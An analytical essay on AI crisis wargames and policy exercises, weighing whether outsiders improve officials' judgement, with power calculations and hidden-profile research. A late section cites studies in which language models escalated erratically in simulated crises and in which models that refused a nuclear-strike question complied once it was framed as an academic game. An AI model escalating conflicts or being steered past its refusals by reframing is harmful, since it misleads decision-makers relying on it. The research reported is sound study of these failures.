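| Robot Insurgency | 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts, in cabinet roles | Not knowing who or what is behind an attack | Build the means to analyse AI quickly, protect infrastructure, and write a response plan | The US government, with companies and other countries, including China |
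| Viral Uplift | 119 officials, analysts and subject experts | AI-designed diseases, and whether to restrict models or pursue the people who misuse them | Improve biological surveillance and early warning | The US government |
| European sessions | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries, in cabinet roles | When cyberattacks become a national crisis, and reliance on a developer's own account of its model | Agree thresholds in advance and test models independently | National governments, with allies |
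| Business and civil society study | Interviews, literature and five exercises | Risks that arise mostly outside government and move faster than regulation | Manage risks inside companies, reward safety through the market, and prepare workers and communities | Developers, customers, investors, insurers, employers, unions and charities |
| Ottawa workshop | About 30 officials, researchers and company representatives, as themselves | A wide range of futures, including superintelligence within five years | Start preparing now and lay the foundations for international agreements | Governments, acting together |

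The exercises differ most clearly in the last column. Participants in cabinet roles assigned most of the work to governments, while those in the study of business and civil society assigned it to organisations outside government. This is unsurprising, since each group was asked what its own side could do. The Ottawa participants had no roles, but a government office co-hosted their exercise, and they also addressed their advice to governments.

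The groups agreed more about the lack of reliable information on what an AI system could do. In Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European sessions, players couldn't make good decisions without it, and they wanted the government to have its own experts or quick access to a company's. Cibralic and colleagues proposed that developers document the safety of their own systems. The two ideas are compatible if government experts check the developers' documents. Without that check, a minister would be in the same position as the officials who could ask only FlowGPT's maker.

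Nearly everyone also wanted decisions made before a crisis. The European officials asked for thresholds, the Robot Insurgency players for a response plan, and Cibralic and colleagues for escalation routes inside companies. RAND's notetakers look for missing plans, which makes this conclusion more likely. The Ottawa workshop used a different method and also recommended that governments prepare early, which gives the point a little more support.

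Support for international cooperation was wide, but its strength depended on the threat. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to work with China against a rogue AI. In Two Moonshots, where China was the competitor, players were split on cooperation. The same people might well have given both answers. Civil society groups have also made demands at international AI summits, but they arrived with those positions and had not gone through a simulated crisis first.

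The groups considered ordinary people in different ways. Players in cabinet roles thought about panic, public messages and the economic side effects of emergency measures. Cibralic and colleagues treat jobs, retraining and trust as a third of the task. Robot Insurgency players did ask what a shutdown would do to society, but they treated those effects as a drawback of the response, while the business and civil society study treats effects on society as something to plan for even if no attack comes.

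None of these rows is a clean comparison of officials with outsiders. Analysts filled most of the cabinet seats in Robot Insurgency, and subject experts played in Viral Uplift. Only the European sessions and the fourth run of Robot Insurgency consisted entirely of current or former officials.

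## Whether the difference comes from the people or from the exercise

Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down hospitals. A group of officials advises keeping the model online under government supervision because businesses depend on it, while a group of AI researchers and campaigners advises switching it off. They might disagree because outsiders are more cautious than officials, but there could be other causes, and published exercises seldom rule them out.

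### Four explanations for one disagreement

The difference may come from the people. The researchers may know how unreliable supervision of such a model would be, or the officials may have seen a hasty shutdown go wrong in another industry. If so, the two groups would still disagree if they swapped roles.

The participants' assigned roles could also explain the difference. Perhaps the officials played the cabinet and the outsiders played the heads of charities and unions. Whoever plays the finance minister has to ask what a shutdown would cost, a question the head of a patients' charity can leave to others. In that case, the officials would also have wanted a shutdown if they had played the charity.

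The players at the two tables may instead have read different scenarios. If the officials' version alone mentioned a Chinese company waiting to take over the model's customers, the officials had a reason for caution that the outsiders never saw. In RAND's exercises, players' attitude to China similarly depended on whether the threat was a Chinese project or a rogue AI.

Finally, the facilitators or the rules may have differed. One facilitator might rule that supervision works, and another that the criminals get round it within a day. Participants at the second table would then have little choice but to switch the model off, whatever their backgrounds.

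### What 43 games taught their facilitators

Intelligence Rising is the AI exercise with the longest published record of play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games and almost 200 hours, though they relied more on memory than on records. The three facilitators chose three questions: what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how running the game had changed their own views. Alexander Saeri, the only co-author who wasn't a facilitator, gave each of them a summary of the forms they had filled in for their own games. Each facilitator then listed answers alone, and Saeri led a session in which they grouped the answers using virtual sticky notes.

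Answers to the question about recurring behaviour fell into twelve clusters. Technology companies almost always raced each other when research was public. Espionage and cyberattacks were common, and teams often behaved well in public while cheating in secret. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI. A few groups agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, but at least one party usually broke the agreement.

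In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait until it was safer. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew about AI safety before they arrived, and in at least 10 of the games more than half already worked in AI development or governance. People who worry about dangerous AI still deployed it when they played a company in a race, which suggests that roles and rules can outweigh what players believe. However, a player in the last turn of a four-hour game also has little to lose by taking the risk.

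There is some evidence that the difference comes from the people. The facilitators noticed that players with technical backgrounds focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. But backgrounds varied mostly from one game to the next, so a group of engineers may also have had a different facilitator or a different year's version of the news.

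The games also show how much a role depends on the player's idea of it. The players, mainly from Europe and the United States, tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the American government. The facilitators write that over the years they became more accepting of China "winning" the race, as long as an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They reached this view partly by watching Westerners imagine how Chinese leaders would act. They acknowledge that players felt more comfortable in Western roles, and that a confident portrayal may not be accurate. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

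Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The facilitators regularly swapped lessons, so their three lists of answers were not independent. They recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks, and they accept that they pushed the stories in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to. They also pooled online and in-person games. Players were more creative in person, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that people in online games tended to lose interest or work on their emails. The facilitators didn't think these differences changed the stories. This is hard to check because they mostly describe patterns as happening "often" or "usually" and give few counts.

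### Lessons built into the rules

Some of these patterns result partly from the game's design. The table pairs several rules with the lessons the facilitators drew.

| Rule or ruling | Pattern in the games |
|---|---|
| Companies race ahead and cause new problems unless governments act early | Government policy is slow and reactive |
| The American team faces an election every two turns, which a dice roll decides | Elections disrupt American strategy, and China is steadier |
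| An American attempt to nationalise a company must pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts | Nationalisation is easier in China |
| After a treaty, the facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply | Parties often break agreements |
| Each team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls separately for its safety, and one unsafe system spoils the ending | Races between several developers end badly |

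The last rule has a large effect because the probabilities multiply. If each system has a 75% chance of being safe, the world has a 75% chance of a good ending with one developer, 56% with two and 42% with three, even if every team is equally careful. Real developers use similar methods, so their systems might tend to be safe or unsafe together. An extra developer would then add less danger than it does in the exercise, where each system gets an independent dice roll.

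The penalty for neglecting safety research works in a similar way. A player who left the Paris session believing that neglecting safety leads to disaster had learned what the designers believed when they wrote the rules. But the players themselves chose to neglect safety. The rules made safety research compete with faster progress for the same resources but didn't force anyone to choose speed.

The designers reply, according to TIME, that the game is meant to convey urgency, not to predict the future. CSER says the game aims to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, and later found to their chagrin that the faster version was closer to the truth.

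This is a good defence of the game as training. A fire drill has to assume a fire, but it isn't evidence that the building will burn. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues also use the games to support advice to governments, including that they should examine nationalising AI companies early. Gruetzemacher told Axios he hoped playing would help the Trump administration realise that developers need to coordinate. He had reached that conclusion before any of those officials had played, so their agreement afterwards would be weak evidence for it.

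The choice of roles can also determine in advance what players learn about outsiders. In early, unstructured versions, the designers tried adding teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it. Those teams had few moves and rarely affected the outcome, and the later game has only states and technology companies. That may be realistic, since power over AI is very concentrated. But a campaigner in the game has to play a government or a company, so players can't learn from it what campaigners might achieve in their own role.

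### Experiments on elites and the public

Experiments that give different groups the same task provide better evidence about whether the difference comes from the people. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, that compared political elites with ordinary citizens. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. In each experiment, researchers randomly gave some participants a different version of a question and measured how much this changed their answers. Kertzer then compared the size of the change in the two groups.

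Kertzer usually couldn't detect a difference between how elites and the public responded. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that he covered 162 such comparisons from 26 studies. The groups responded significantly differently in 39 of them (24%), or 19 (about 12%) after a correction for the false positives expected from so many comparisons.

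Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of 5,741 American foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public, using 1,504 matched survey questions answered between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' views, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the kinds of people who become leaders more than from their being leaders. Organisers who choose outsiders similar to the officials in age, education and background should probably expect less disagreement.

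These results weaken the premise that outsiders think differently, but perhaps not as much as the 12% figure suggests. When Guntermann and Lenz removed 23 comparisons they judged irrelevant, such as placebos, and combined similar ones, the share of significant differences rose to 23%. More importantly, only 28 of the remaining treatments had a significant effect on the public. If a change in wording affects neither group, elites and the public will look alike even if they think differently. Among those 28, the groups differed 43% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because some of the 28 were likely included only because the public happened to react strongly by chance. Guntermann and Lenz think 28 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

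Kertzer compared officials with ordinary citizens, not with the outsiders who take part in AI exercises. A machine-learning professor or a venture capitalist has more in common with a senior official than most citizens do, which should narrow the gap. But the professor also knows things about AI that the official and the average citizen don't, and few of these experiments would have measured the effect of that knowledge.

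People can also share the public's opinions without knowing that they do. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) used seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024 and found that foreign policy elites consistently believed the public was more isolationist than it was. A cabinet drawn from these elites might misjudge how voters would react to an AI treaty even if it shared the voters' opinion of it. Including an opinion poll in the briefing papers would correct this more cheaply than adding a player.

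In five experiments by Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas, local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. Willingness was strongest among committed ideologues, people who saw their opponents as especially threatening, and politicians in very competitive districts. A politician's district is part of their situation, so the results also suggest that someone's situation can matter more than whether they belong to the elite.

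### What a wargame can establish

Survey experiments are easy to control, but answering a question at home is not much like sitting in a crisis meeting. Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argued in 2021 that wargames come closer to real decisions. Tecott (2022) summarises their case in *Article Review 157*, saying that players are more immersed than survey respondents, interact with each other, and face the consequences of their own choices. Elite players also resemble real decision-makers more closely than ordinary respondents do. The three researchers think wargames are best used to explain why people made a decision, and warn against using them to predict outcomes. They also acknowledge that making a game more immersive can make it harder to isolate the effect of any single factor.

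Rachel Tecott, who taught at the US Naval War College, thinks they understate what the method can do. She argues that if a game identifies what causes a decision, it should improve estimates of what people will decide in similar circumstances, as long as researchers run it many times and vary one thing. She is more doubtful about realism, since no game can reproduce the stakes of a decision that might kill millions. She also warns that adjudicators sometimes steer a game toward the outcome they want, and that a game designed for teaching may differ from one designed for research. The last warning applies directly to the 43-game record of Intelligence Rising, which is mainly a teaching game.

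The record of older games supports the caution about prediction. Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, reviewed a sample of declassified games, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors, though he still considers such games invaluable. Rubel (2019), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, judges what people learn from a game by how useful it is in the situation where they want to apply it. By that standard, an exercise that is good enough to find a missing phone number can still be far too weak to show that officials and outsiders think differently.

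### Separating the person from the role

A better design would have officials and outsiders each play both kinds of role in the same scenario. Some tables of officials would play the cabinet, and others would play the leaders of companies, unions and charities. Tables of outsiders would divide the same way. Every table would finish by answering the same question, such as whether the government should order the model to be taken offline. A coin toss would decide each table's roles, and each facilitator would run all four kinds of table from the same script.

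The invented percentages below show why all four are necessary. They give the share of tables that want the shutdown under three different explanations.

| Who plays what | People explain the gap | Roles explain the gap | It takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials in state roles | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Officials in non-state roles | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Outsiders in state roles | 75% | 50% | 50% |
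| Outsiders in non-state roles | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The explanations differ only in the middle rows. An organiser who casts officials as ministers and outsiders as campaigners can't tell which explanation is right, because that casting produces only the top and bottom rows.

Organisers can randomly assign the roles people play, but not whether they have worked in government. If officials and outsiders still differed after swapping roles, the cause might be government experience, or it might be age or education. Organisers would need to record these characteristics and compare officials with outsiders of similar age and education.

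### How many tables it would take

*Wargame SITREP 230322 N5/N7 Plans/Design* (Rocky Mountain Navy, 2023) lists Schneider's requirements for a wargame that answers a question. They include the right players, control of bias, and enough players and repeat games. A standard calculation gives the number of players and games needed here.

Suppose that 50% of officials' tables and 75% of outsiders' tables would choose the shutdown if the organisers could run the exercise for ever. They want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of tables in each group is then approximately:

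(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.50)² ≈ 55

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much results vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tables.

The calculation counts tables rather than people because each table makes one decision. After twelve people have argued for two hours, their answers are no longer independent, and one persuasive former general may have swayed the rest.

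Two groups of 55 tables make 110 tables, or about 1,300 people at twelve to a table. Half of each group's tables would play state roles and half non-state roles, so the same 110 tables would also test the effect of roles. Confirming the "it takes both" pattern would need about 470 tables.

RAND ran each of its published American scenarios only four to ten times. If it had used four tables of officials and four of outsiders, a standard exact test would show a significant difference only if all four tables on one side chose the shutdown and none on the other did. If the true rates of choosing the shutdown were 50% and 75%, that would happen about one time in fifty. Even with ten tables on each side, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 9%.

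The full design is demanding but not unreasonable. At its pace of 52 exercises a year, RAND could complete 110 runs of a single scenario in a little over two years if it could find enough officials willing to play.

### Cheaper steps

The most efficient method is to ask all the players privately what they would do before anyone speaks. Their answers are then independent, so the same calculation gives a sample of 55 officials and 55 outsiders, about five tables of each. If the two groups already disagree at that point, the difference can't come from the roles or the facilitator.

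Organisers should ask players again after play, and separate what each player recommended in the role from what they would recommend as themselves. If an official argued for a shutdown while playing the head of a charity but privately opposes it, that is direct evidence of the role's effect, and collecting it takes one extra question. After play, answers from the same table are no longer independent, so organisers need more tables or more cautious conclusions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were preparing a separate study that uses surveys and interviews to measure how their game affects players.

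Facilitators' influence is also fairly easy to check. Two facilitators can rule separately on the same written moves, and organisers can publish how often the two disagree. Organisers can also test a built-in assumption, such as the odds of disaster, by running the game with different odds and telling the players what they are. If teams neglect safety just as much when the danger is high, their behaviour has more to do with the race than with their estimate of the risk.

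Organisers could run decision games, the shortest kind of exercise, with many more groups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think these games work online without much loss in data quality. Players would feel less pressure than in a full exercise, but organisers could give dozens of groups exactly the same crisis, with no facilitator improvising the result.

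## The argument that outsiders improve a group's judgement

One argument for inviting outsiders is that a group with outsiders in it will make better decisions. The argument has four premises:

1. Officials deciding alone miss considerations that matter.
2. Outsiders know some of the things that officials miss.
3. The group will hear what the outsiders know and use it.
4. The improvement is worth the cost in time and secrecy.

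A historian in a policy exercise may know what the officials have overlooked, but this improves the decision only if the historian mentions it and the others change their minds.

### What officials miss

Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them comes from an essay on war games published in 1987. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes the essay at length. Schelling thought games had several other advantages, such as motivating people and letting them try out policies they wouldn't yet propose seriously, but that careful analysis could in principle produce the same insights without a game. He called his remark an "impossibility theorem" because it described something analysis could not do.

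Schelling was arguing for games, though, and two teams of officials can surprise each other. His point supports inviting outsiders only if officials tend to overlook the same things, which is plausible for people with similar careers who read the same briefings. RAND's exercises give modest support, since the one Robot Insurgency group without outside analysts raised most of the concerns the others did.

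The psychologist Irving Janis described a different failure, which he called groupthink. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) quotes the standard definition, in which members' "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". Janis's best-known example was the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Some of President Kennedy's advisers had doubts about the plan but did not press them, so unlike in Schelling's problem, somebody had already thought of the missing consideration.

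Janis recommended bringing in outside experts to challenge the group. But he also praised the way Kennedy's advisers handled the Cuban missile crisis, a year and a half after the Bay of Pigs, and many of the same people took part in both decisions. If he was right about both, a group can improve a great deal by changing how it works, even if its membership hardly changes. Like Neustadt and May, though, he chose his cases with hindsight, so they are weak evidence. Schelling mentions another remedy in his essay. Players can criticise their own government's policies fairly safely when they are playing somebody else. An official cast as the Chinese president may voice a doubt that she would keep to herself in a real meeting.

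### When another opinion reduces the error

Suppose a cyberattack by an AI system has shut down a power grid, and a cabinet has to estimate how many days the repairs will take. Three officials guess 10, 12 and 14, and the cabinet uses their average, 12. The repairs actually take 30 days, so the cabinet's error is 18 days and its squared error is 18², or 324.

A simple identity relates the group's error to the errors of its members:

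group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the guesses

The average of the individuals' squared errors always equals the group's squared error plus the spread. The spread is the variance, the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. This is true because each person's error is the group's error plus that person's distance from the group's average. Squaring and averaging these sums leaves only the group's squared error and the spread, since the distances add up to zero and the cross terms cancel.

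Two outsiders then join the group, a grid engineer who guesses 20 and an insurer who guesses 50. The new average is 21.2. The table shows what happens if the true figure is 30 and if it is 12.

| True figure | Who guesses | Average individual squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Officials | 326.67 | 2.67 | 324 |
| 30 days | Officials and outsiders | 296 | 218.56 | 77.44 |
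| 12 days | Officials | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 12 days | Officials and outsiders | 303.2 | 218.56 | 84.64 |

If the truth is 30 days, the outsiders cut the squared error by about three quarters. The insurer's guess is off by 20 days, as much as the worst official's, but it helps because it is wrong in the other direction. If the truth is 12 days, the same two outsiders turn a perfect estimate into a poor one. The spread of the guesses is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the truth. Additional guesses help only when they raise the spread by more than they raise the average individual error.

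In this example, the outsiders help if the true figure is above 16.6 days, halfway between the old average and the new one. The cabinet can't know that in advance, so it needs some reason to think its officials are all wrong in the same direction, for instance because they all relied on one optimistic briefing from the power company. People from different professions can share a bias too. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so averaging their forecasts could not have removed the error.

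A cautious cabinet could use the median of the five guesses, which is 14. Its squared error is 4 if the truth is 12 and 256 if the truth is 30, so the median would remove most of the risk of including outsiders, but also most of the benefit.

### Hong and Page's theorem

The identity is little help when a group has to choose a plan, because plans such as a blockade and a treaty cannot be averaged. The social scientist Scott Page argues in *Making the Difference* that people with different tools have a further advantage in solving problems, because tools can achieve more in combination than separately. The best-known support for this idea is a theorem he published with Lu Hong in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

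The theorem is about searching for the best of a finite number of solutions. Each "problem solver" is a rule that takes one solution and returns another that is at least as good. Hong and Page assume that every solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution, but that another solver in the pool can always improve on the solution where it stopped. They also assume that one solver has the best average result. The members of a group take turns improving the same solution. Under these conditions, a large enough group drawn at random will almost certainly beat a group of the same size made up of the best individual performers.

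*Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, explains why the result that a random group can outperform a group of the best solvers is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. The rival group is the fifty best solvers from 10,000 rolls, who will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best one. Those copies all get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than one solver alone. The random group succeeds because it contains all six solvers, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together will find the answer.

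Hong and Page's theorem compares a whole pool of solvers working together with one solver working alone, on a problem they assume the pool can solve and the single solver can't. Thompson concludes that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Employers also can't hire identical copies of one applicant, and fifty similar people would at least divide up the work.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten rules chosen at random from 6,840 beat the ten best performers at finding the highest of 2,000 values. Thompson got the same result. But when she picked groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributes the random group's success to randomness, which often improves search algorithms. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes that diversity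 may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't reliably show when.

Hong and Page's argument is also difficult to apply to policy exercises because their solvers all agree on which of two solutions is better. RAND's players in Two Moonshots disagreed about how much a lead over China was worth, so one player could see a proposal as an improvement and another could see it as a mistake. A clever suggestion from an outsider doesn't settle that kind of disagreement.

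Organisers need a specific reason to invite outsiders, because neither the identity nor the theorem gives them a general one. For example, the grid engineer knows how long it takes to replace a large transformer, and nobody in the cabinet does.

### Hidden profiles

An outsider who knows the crucial fact still has to get the group to use it. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profiles", tasks in which the group as a whole has enough information to find the best option but each member's share points to a worse one.

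Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three fictional candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. In 18 groups, every student read all the information, and 83% of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, with a different pair for each member. The students could have recovered the full list by talking, and the experimenters had warned them that their information might be incomplete, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

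Discussion didn't correct the students' first impressions. In the groups with divided information, support for A fell slightly after the discussion. The students remembered more of the winning candidate's good points afterwards, although most had read those points beforehand. Stasser and Titus reason that a fact four people know has four chances of coming up, and that people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer.

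Later studies found much the same. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information, as Sharika and colleagues report. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, add that the share of unique facts a group discussed had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of its decision, which is strong for this kind of research. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and also found that teams that shared more information performed better.

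Experienced decision-makers are not much better than students at this. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a hiring task to 141 paid board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in groups of three. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, eight (19%) chose the best candidate. The task was easy with all the facts, since all eight board members who saw the full profiles in a pre-test chose the right person. Yet the groups were fairly confident in their choices. When two or three members started with the same preference, the group adopted it 83% of the time.

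People can also fail to use a fact they have heard. In an experiment in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, people first studied their own partial information and then read the record of a discussion that included all the facts. Hardly any of them solved the problem, even though no group was there to pressure them.

### One historian among eleven officials

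Suppose a cabinet in an exercise is drafting an offer to China that begins with a full survey of Chinese data centres. All twelve players have read the same intelligence briefing. Only the historian knows that Bernard Baruch's 1946 plan also began with a survey of the other side's resources, and that Henry Wallace objected to it for that reason. The historian mentions this once. Nobody else can confirm it or add to it, and the other eleven players can keep discussing the briefing.

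In the student experiment, seven groups found the best candidate despite divided information, and in all of them at least two members had favoured that candidate from the start. This suggests that having a second supporter may help, though seven groups are too few to prove much, and in the Dutch study the best candidate twice won with only one initial supporter. Still, it would be sensible for organisers to invite two people who know the relevant history, or to have the historian brief another player beforehand. They could also put the fact in everybody's briefing papers, which would make it shared information and mean the historian no longer has to be in the room.

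These experiments may exaggerate the historian's difficulty. The students could not tell who knew what, whereas everyone in an exercise can see that one player is a historian. Nicholson and colleagues cite a study in which making it clearer who knew what improved both the exchange of information and the decision. But the experiments may also understate the difficulty, because "has a good record on student housing" is much easier to understand and weigh than a disputed precedent from 1946. Unlike the students, outsiders with shares or donors to protect may also have reasons to keep a fact to themselves.

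Groups often fall back on topics everyone understands. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel whose members come from different fields and end up discussing the applicant's track record. Players in an AI exercise might similarly spend an hour on how the public will react, a subject on which they all have an opinion, while the one person who understands the model's safety tests says very little.

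### Ways of running the meeting that help

The most useful change is probably to exchange facts before anyone states a preference. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups that did this solved the problem, compared with 7% of groups that stated their preferences first. Organisers can still survey the players privately beforehand, as long as nobody reads the answers out.

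Believing there is an answer to find also helps a group. In *Discovery of hidden profiles by decision making groups*, students discussed a murder mystery. When critical clues were divided among the members, 67% of the groups that thought they had enough evidence identified the murderer, against 35% of those that thought they didn't. A facilitator can honestly tell participants they have enough evidence for some questions, such as who launched a cyberattack, if the scenario contains enough clues. Saying so would be misleading for a question like whether China will keep a treaty.

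Letting people keep notes may also help. In Sharika and colleagues' hiring task, participants could use notes they had made beforehand, and 23 of 44 groups chose correctly. The Dutch board members had to rely on memory. The studies also differed in other ways, so notes may explain only part of the gap in results.

Real disagreement is useful, but assigned disagreement has a weaker record. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, found that groups paid more attention to facts known to only one member when a minority had started with a different preference. Coffeng and colleagues tested two procedures, asking some groups to give each member a candidate to argue for and others to fill in a sheet of pros and cons. Three of the 21 groups using either procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21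 that just talked, but chance could easily explain the difference. The procedures took longer and left people more convinced that they had weighed the arguments properly. An organiser who asks one official to "play the outsider" could be falsely reassured in the same way.

Nicholson and colleagues tested a different approach, based on a management technique called the premortem. Groups doing a hiring task imagined that their decision had already gone badly wrong, gave reasons for the failure and could then change their minds. This improved both their information exchange and their decisions. A premortem would fit easily between the two turns of a RAND exercise.

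Adding people to a group has drawbacks. Tausczik and Huang gave a hidden-profile task to online groups of between 4 and 32 people. The larger groups tended to share more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings, and medium-sized groups did best. An organiser who wants a wider range of knowledge in the group may therefore have to leave out some officials.

### Leaks, clearances and speed

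Each extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. For illustration, if everyone in a group had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with twelve people and 15% with sixteen. Adding four officials would raise the risk as much as adding four outsiders, unless outsiders are more likely to talk. They may be, since they usually have less to lose than an official whose career depends on a security clearance.

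Classified information is a bigger obstacle to including outsiders. A security clearance can take months, so a government has to choose the historian or engineer it wants before a crisis. In a crisis, it tends to turn to people it already knows. In October 1962, Kennedy kept the discussions about Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for about six days. He still sought advice from outside the government during that time, but he sought it from Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had left office almost ten years earlier. Acheson recommended an air strike, which Kennedy rejected.

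If a government instead let outsiders attend without showing them the secret material, the officials would all share information that the outsiders lacked, while each outsider would know things that nobody else did. Groups do worst when information is split in roughly this way. A better option would be to hold an unclassified session first, where the outsiders set out what they know, and have the officials take a written list of their points into the closed meeting.

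Speed matters most when an attack is spreading and does more damage with each hour of discussion. Officials who have twenty minutes to decide whether to disconnect a data centre need somebody who knows how to do it, and they don't have time for a careful exchange of facts.

These drawbacks are all much smaller in an exercise. The scenario is fictional, so a leak gives away little unless it reveals a real weakness in the country's defences. The players have set aside several hours, and there is time beforehand to choose suitable people. If an outsider points out something important, officials can write it into their plans and use it in a crisis, when there is no time to consult outsiders. The argument from better judgement is therefore stronger for exercises than for the crisis meetings they imitate.

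### Language models in place of the missing experts

If the aim is only to raise considerations that officials would otherwise miss, a language model might do it more cheaply than outsiders. It is available immediately and can run on a government's own computers, which makes leaks less of a worry. The same model can also play different roles, such as a historian or an insurer.

There is some early evidence for this. In April 2025 IQT and the CIA ran a game in which six people worked with AI assistants on a geopolitical crisis. According to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, three-quarters of the participants said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so presumably some players didn't answer. It's also unclear from the account whether the suggestions were any good. But the game ran on GPT-4o, and current models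 are far more capable, so they should be better at suggesting options.

It is less clear that a model can stand in for several different people. In a trial before the game, the team gave each player a "personalised" assistant and was surprised by how alike the assistants behaved. The small model used in that trial also leaned towards diplomacy, even when that didn't suit its assigned character. Thompson's complaint about clones applies here, because ten copies of one model labelled historian, investor and campaigner may all get stuck in the same place. They would add little to the spread term in the error identity. Larger models play characters more faithfully, and an organiser could use models from several companies, though those may have learned from much the same text. The Snow Globe team says it aims to support human officers and doesn't claim to replace specialists.

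Models' choices in simulated crises have also been erratic. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews several earlier studies. In one, most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. In another, set in a crisis between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and their answers changed with the details of the scenario. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) adds that the models in the US–China study could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. That is a serious fault in a substitute for an expert on China, whose main job is to explain how Chinese leaders differ from others.

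How a question is framed can determine whether a model answers it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

Human players are also sensitive to wording, and a researcher can rerun a model hundreds of times to measure how much its answers vary, which isn't possible with a person. Most of these findings also concern models making decisions. A model that escalates too quickly when playing a president may still be very good at listing what the president's advisers have forgotten, and people can check the list before they act on it.

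Organisers could test fairly easily whether human outsiders add anything to such a list. Before the game, they would ask several models what officials are likely to overlook in the scenario and give every player the answers. During play, a notetaker would record each new point, who raised it and whether it changed the group's advice. Afterwards, someone would judge which points mattered without knowing which came from outsiders.

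## The argument that outsiders make decisions more legitimate

Even if the notetaker in such a test found that the outsiders had raised no points beyond those in the language models' output, there might still be a reason to include them. People can have a fair complaint about how their leaders reached a decision, even a sensible one. If five governments agreed in private on which jobs AI may take over, a translator could think the list reasonable but object that nobody had asked her.

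Her complaint is about legitimacy, which gives people reason to accept a decision as rightly made. Legitimacy matters less for an exercise than for the treaties and emergency powers that participants rehearse in it.

### Government by, for and with the people

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, in which citizens take part and their rulers respond to them. Output legitimacy comes from government for the people, in which policies solve people's problems. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how well the process between input and output works and on whether it is accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

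An AI treaty could have one of these kinds of legitimacy without the others. Elected governments might negotiate it in secret, or negotiate it openly and produce something useless. A historian who spots a flaw in the draft improves the output, but that is the same as the argument from better judgement. A rights group that attends the negotiations mainly improves the throughput, because it can tell the public what happened and press the negotiators for reasons. It adds to the input only if it represents somebody.

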